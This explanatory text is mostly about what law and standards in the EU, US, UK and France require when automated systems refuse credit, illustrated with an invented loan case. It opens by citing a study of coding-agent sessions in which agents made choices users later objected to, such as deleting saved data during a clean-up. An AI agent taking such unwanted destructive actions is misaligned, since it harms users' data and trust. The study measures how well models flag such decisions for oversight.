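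It is harder for a model to find the decisions a user would want to know about. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 100 real programming sessions, many of which included a choice the user later objected to, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. Eight models read each session up to that point and tried to identify the decision that needed checking. The best score was 0.51 out of 1. Organising the evidence by activity beforehand raised the top score only to 0.52, but it helped some weaker models more. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, improved from 0.38 to 0.48.

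Users of agents can rely only so far on automatic lists of assumptions, because a model that writes them will miss some. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their lists by hand, which would defeat the purpose in everyday use. As a sensible compromise, the model could link each assumption it finds to the step where the agent made it, and the user could spot-check a few important actions that the list doesn't mention.

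## What law and standards say about how much to explain

Users of an AI agent can usually open its record if they doubt the result, but a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software normally sees only what the bank sends. Several laws therefore regulate what the bank has to include.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank has trained a model that gives applicants points for six factors, and it automatically refuses anyone with fewer than 100 points in total. One applicant gets 86 (the figures are invented):

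| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who only just pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 21 | 30 |
| Existing debt | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Late payments | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Savings | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 86 | 102 | 115 |

According to the bank's data, she owes €12,000, which earns her 8 points for debt. If she owed less than €5,000, she would get 24 points instead, and her total of 102 would be enough. A perfect payment record alone would bring her total only to 97.

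US rules state that a bank does not adequately explain a credit decision by telling an applicant only that her score was too low. The EU's highest court has ruled that sending her the model with every calculation is not an adequate explanation either.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her too great a risk. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

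An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK sued, and an expert appointed by the court in Vienna drew up a list of what the firm should give her:

- her personal data used in the calculation
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

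The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. For the refused loan, the expert's list would include the applicant's column of the table and the €5,000 limit.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". It noted that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "important" in the Spanish, and treated these meanings as complementary. It also relied on the GDPR's requirement that information be concise and intelligible, and on the purpose of the information, which is to let people contest a decision.

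A company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't avoid the duty by saying its system is complicated. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to giving an overturning change, such as the applicant's debt being under €5,000.

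Under the ruling, the explanation must be sound, because it must describe what the company "actually applied", but it doesn't have to be complete. It also doesn't have to be detailed enough for CK to verify it herself, though the Vienna court had worried that companies could otherwise give false explanations. CK has a separate right to see her personal data, including the real credit profile, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it sent her. She can therefore check the calculation's inputs and result, but she may have to rely on the firm's account of the steps between them.

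Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The judges ruled that a country can't decide in advance whether people get access. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could then compare the firm's short explanation with its formula, even if CK never saw the formula.

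The right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the Court had already interpreted this broadly in 2023. Under that interpretation, a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if the lender gives it a determining role (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

### Newer European rules

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans. SmarterArticles reports that its rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Applicants can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a human review.

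The AI Act has two articles on explanation, which are much more specific about reasons than its logging duties. Article 13 covers what the provider of a high-risk system gives the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Making instructions more complete can make them less concise, but the Act qualifies both requirements by asking for information that is relevant and comprehensible to deployers. If the bank had bought its model, the instructions should help its staff understand what a score of 86 means, including how accurate the model is.

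Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this includes decisions in which a person took part. A bank that scores loan applicants would have to explain whether the score led to an automatic refusal or a loan officer considered it with other information, which a list of factors wouldn't show. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it may add little for consumer loans. It could matter more in recruitment, where a manager often makes the final decision.

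The European Union's 2026 amendment postponed Article 13 together with the logging duties, so it applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same later dates as Article 13. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since August, but the refused applicant can't use it yet. The exemption for older systems covers both articles.

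### Four reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to explain refusals whether a person or a program makes the decision. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the required notices are meant to make lending decisions transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

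Under the current text of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" isn't enough.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, though it doesn't set a number. Four matches Cowan's estimate of how many chunks people can hold in mind, but the commentary cites no research for it. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without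 adding that the applicant's was too short.

The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. For the refused loan, the two methods give different lists:

| Rank | Compared with those who only just pass | Compared with all applicants |
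|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing debt (10 points below) | Existing debt (12 points below) |
| 2 | Late payments (6) | Income (10) |
| 3 | Length of credit history (4) | Late payments (7) |
| 4 | Time at current address (3) | Length of credit history (5) |

Income is second on one list and missing from the other, yet a bank could send either one for the same model, applicant and decision.

If the bank used a credit score from a credit agency, a different law requires it to tell the applicant up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about her credit. These factors are in addition to the reasons for the refusal, so a letter that follows the advice to give no more than four reasons could still contain nine items.

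These duties have survived recent changes in US policy. The amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 deal mainly with discrimination claims, lenders discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). But the CFPB has withdrawn a 2022 circular about refusals based on complex algorithms, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The circular explained how the regulator interpreted the rules, so its withdrawal leaves lenders with less guidance but doesn't remove the requirement to give specific and accurate reasons.

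From 1 January 2027, Colorado banks must disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has also adopted rules that extend the law's definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2 December 2026). A list of all the data used could be much longer than four reasons and wouldn't necessarily show which data mattered most.

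### Standards that grade explanations

These laws use words such as "meaningful" and "specific", so companies have to work out how much detail to give. Some standards and guidance instead divide explanations into levels or types.

IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems that an engineering association published in 2021, has scales from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for five groups. These are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. The levels for users are roughly:

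| Level | What users get |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system works |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what the system would do in another situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a longer explanation. A level 1 manual could have 300 pages, while a good level 3 answer could be one sentence. The Court of Justice's suggestion about different personal data resembles level 4, because it tells people what would have happened in another case. The loan officer is a user, but the standard has no separate group for decision subjects such as the applicant. The standard also doesn't prescribe one level for every system, so a buyer or regulator still has to choose.

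The French supervisor of banks and insurers, the ACPR, proposed a scale that does become more exhaustive. Its 2020 discussion paper, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, has four levels:

- Observation describes what an algorithm is for and how it works in general.
- Justification gives the reasons for a result.
- Approximation uses explanation methods to work out how the model behaves.
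- Replication involves examining the code, data and model in enough detail to prove that the algorithm works correctly.

The right level of detail depends on the audience and the risk. For the refused loan, the applicant needs justification. The bank's risk staff might need approximation to check whether the model treats debt sensibly across thousands of applications, and an auditor investigating a serious fault might need replication. Giving the applicant the auditor's version would repeat the mistake the Court of Justice identified.

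*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020) separates explanations by subject instead. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote this guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a research organisation. A process-based explanation covers how an organisation designed, tested and managed its system, while an outcome-based one covers the reasons for a particular decision. To explain fairness, for example, the bank could describe how it tested the model for bias, or tell the applicant whether people in a similar position received the same answer.

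The distinction is useful because a company can write a lot about its process without explaining the outcome. Three pages about the bank's testing might reassure the applicant, but they wouldn't tell her that she was refused because of her debt. The process matters if she suspects that the model disadvantages a particular group, since the points from one case can't show that.

### What the applicant would be told

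A letter written with the Court of Justice's ruling in mind might read: "We gave points for your income, existing debt, late payments, credit history, time at your address and savings, and added them up. You scored 86 and needed 100. If you had owed less than €5,000 instead of €12,000, you would have scored 102."

This takes 43 words. A US letter could list "existing debt, income, late payments, length of credit history" in nine. The table shows how the main content would differ if each rule applied to the same refusal:

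| Rule or guidance | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Which data the bank used and how, possibly with the change that would have led to approval |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The logic, risks and effect of the automated assessment, with a right to review by a person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | That the score led to an automatic refusal, and the main elements of that decision |
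| US Regulation B | The principal reasons, usually no more than four |
| Colorado's law | That the bank used AI, what data it used, and how to correct them |
| ACPR, justification level | Why the model gave her a low score |
| UK guidance | Why the bank refused her, and how it built and checked the model |

Now suppose that €8,000 of the €12,000 debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant owes only €4,000, so the bank should have approved the loan. The US list would be accurate about what the model did but wouldn't reveal the error, because "existing debt" contains no amount. To find it, she would have to check her credit report, which US law lets her request. The longer letter and the data that Colorado requires would both reveal the error immediately.

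### Whether short lists of reasons mislead

The two US lists show why critics distrust short explanations. An applicant who reads "income" might look for a better-paid job, but even the average score for income would bring her only to 96. "Late payments" is on both lists, but she could never pass by improving that alone. She can't learn from either list that reducing her debt would be enough. Every item is true, but she could easily conclude that all are equally important or that fixing any one would help.

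Standard forms can add to the problem. The CFPB's sample notice has boxes for reasons such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided", and a lender might tick the closest reason even if its model used a different one. In 2023 guidance, the CFPB warned against "check-the-box exercises" that don't accurately tell people why they were refused. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular on sample forms among the withdrawn guidance.

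Defenders of short lists can reply that the rules already forbid this kind of mistake. Under the instructions in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 202—Sample Notification Forms*, a copy of the Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B, a lender may not tick the closest reason if it used a different factor. It must name the factor it used, even an unusual one. On this view, the problem is lenders giving false reasons, which longer lists would not fix.

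This answers the complaint about inaccurate reasons well, but is a weaker answer to the complaint about accurate reasons that suggest the wrong remedy. It is also harder to apply to complex models. The two selection methods in the commentary compare points factor by factor, which works when a model adds up points. If a model refused people only when they had both high debt and a short credit history, neither factor would have a natural score. The bank would need a method such as SHAP to assign each factor a share of the refusal, and the reasons it listed would depend partly on that method.

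Longer explanations don't solve every problem either. SmarterArticles describes research by three German authors concluding that the most popular explanation methods can't tell people whether a decision about them was wrong. For example, if the bank's model counts someone else's debt as the applicant's, even an accurate explanation of the model would repeat that mistake.

For this applicant, the most useful addition to either US list would be "You would have passed if you had owed less than €5,000 instead of €12,000." It tells her which change would be enough to pass and lets her check the €12,000 figure. Naming the other two factors would make the list more complete but wouldn't help her with either.
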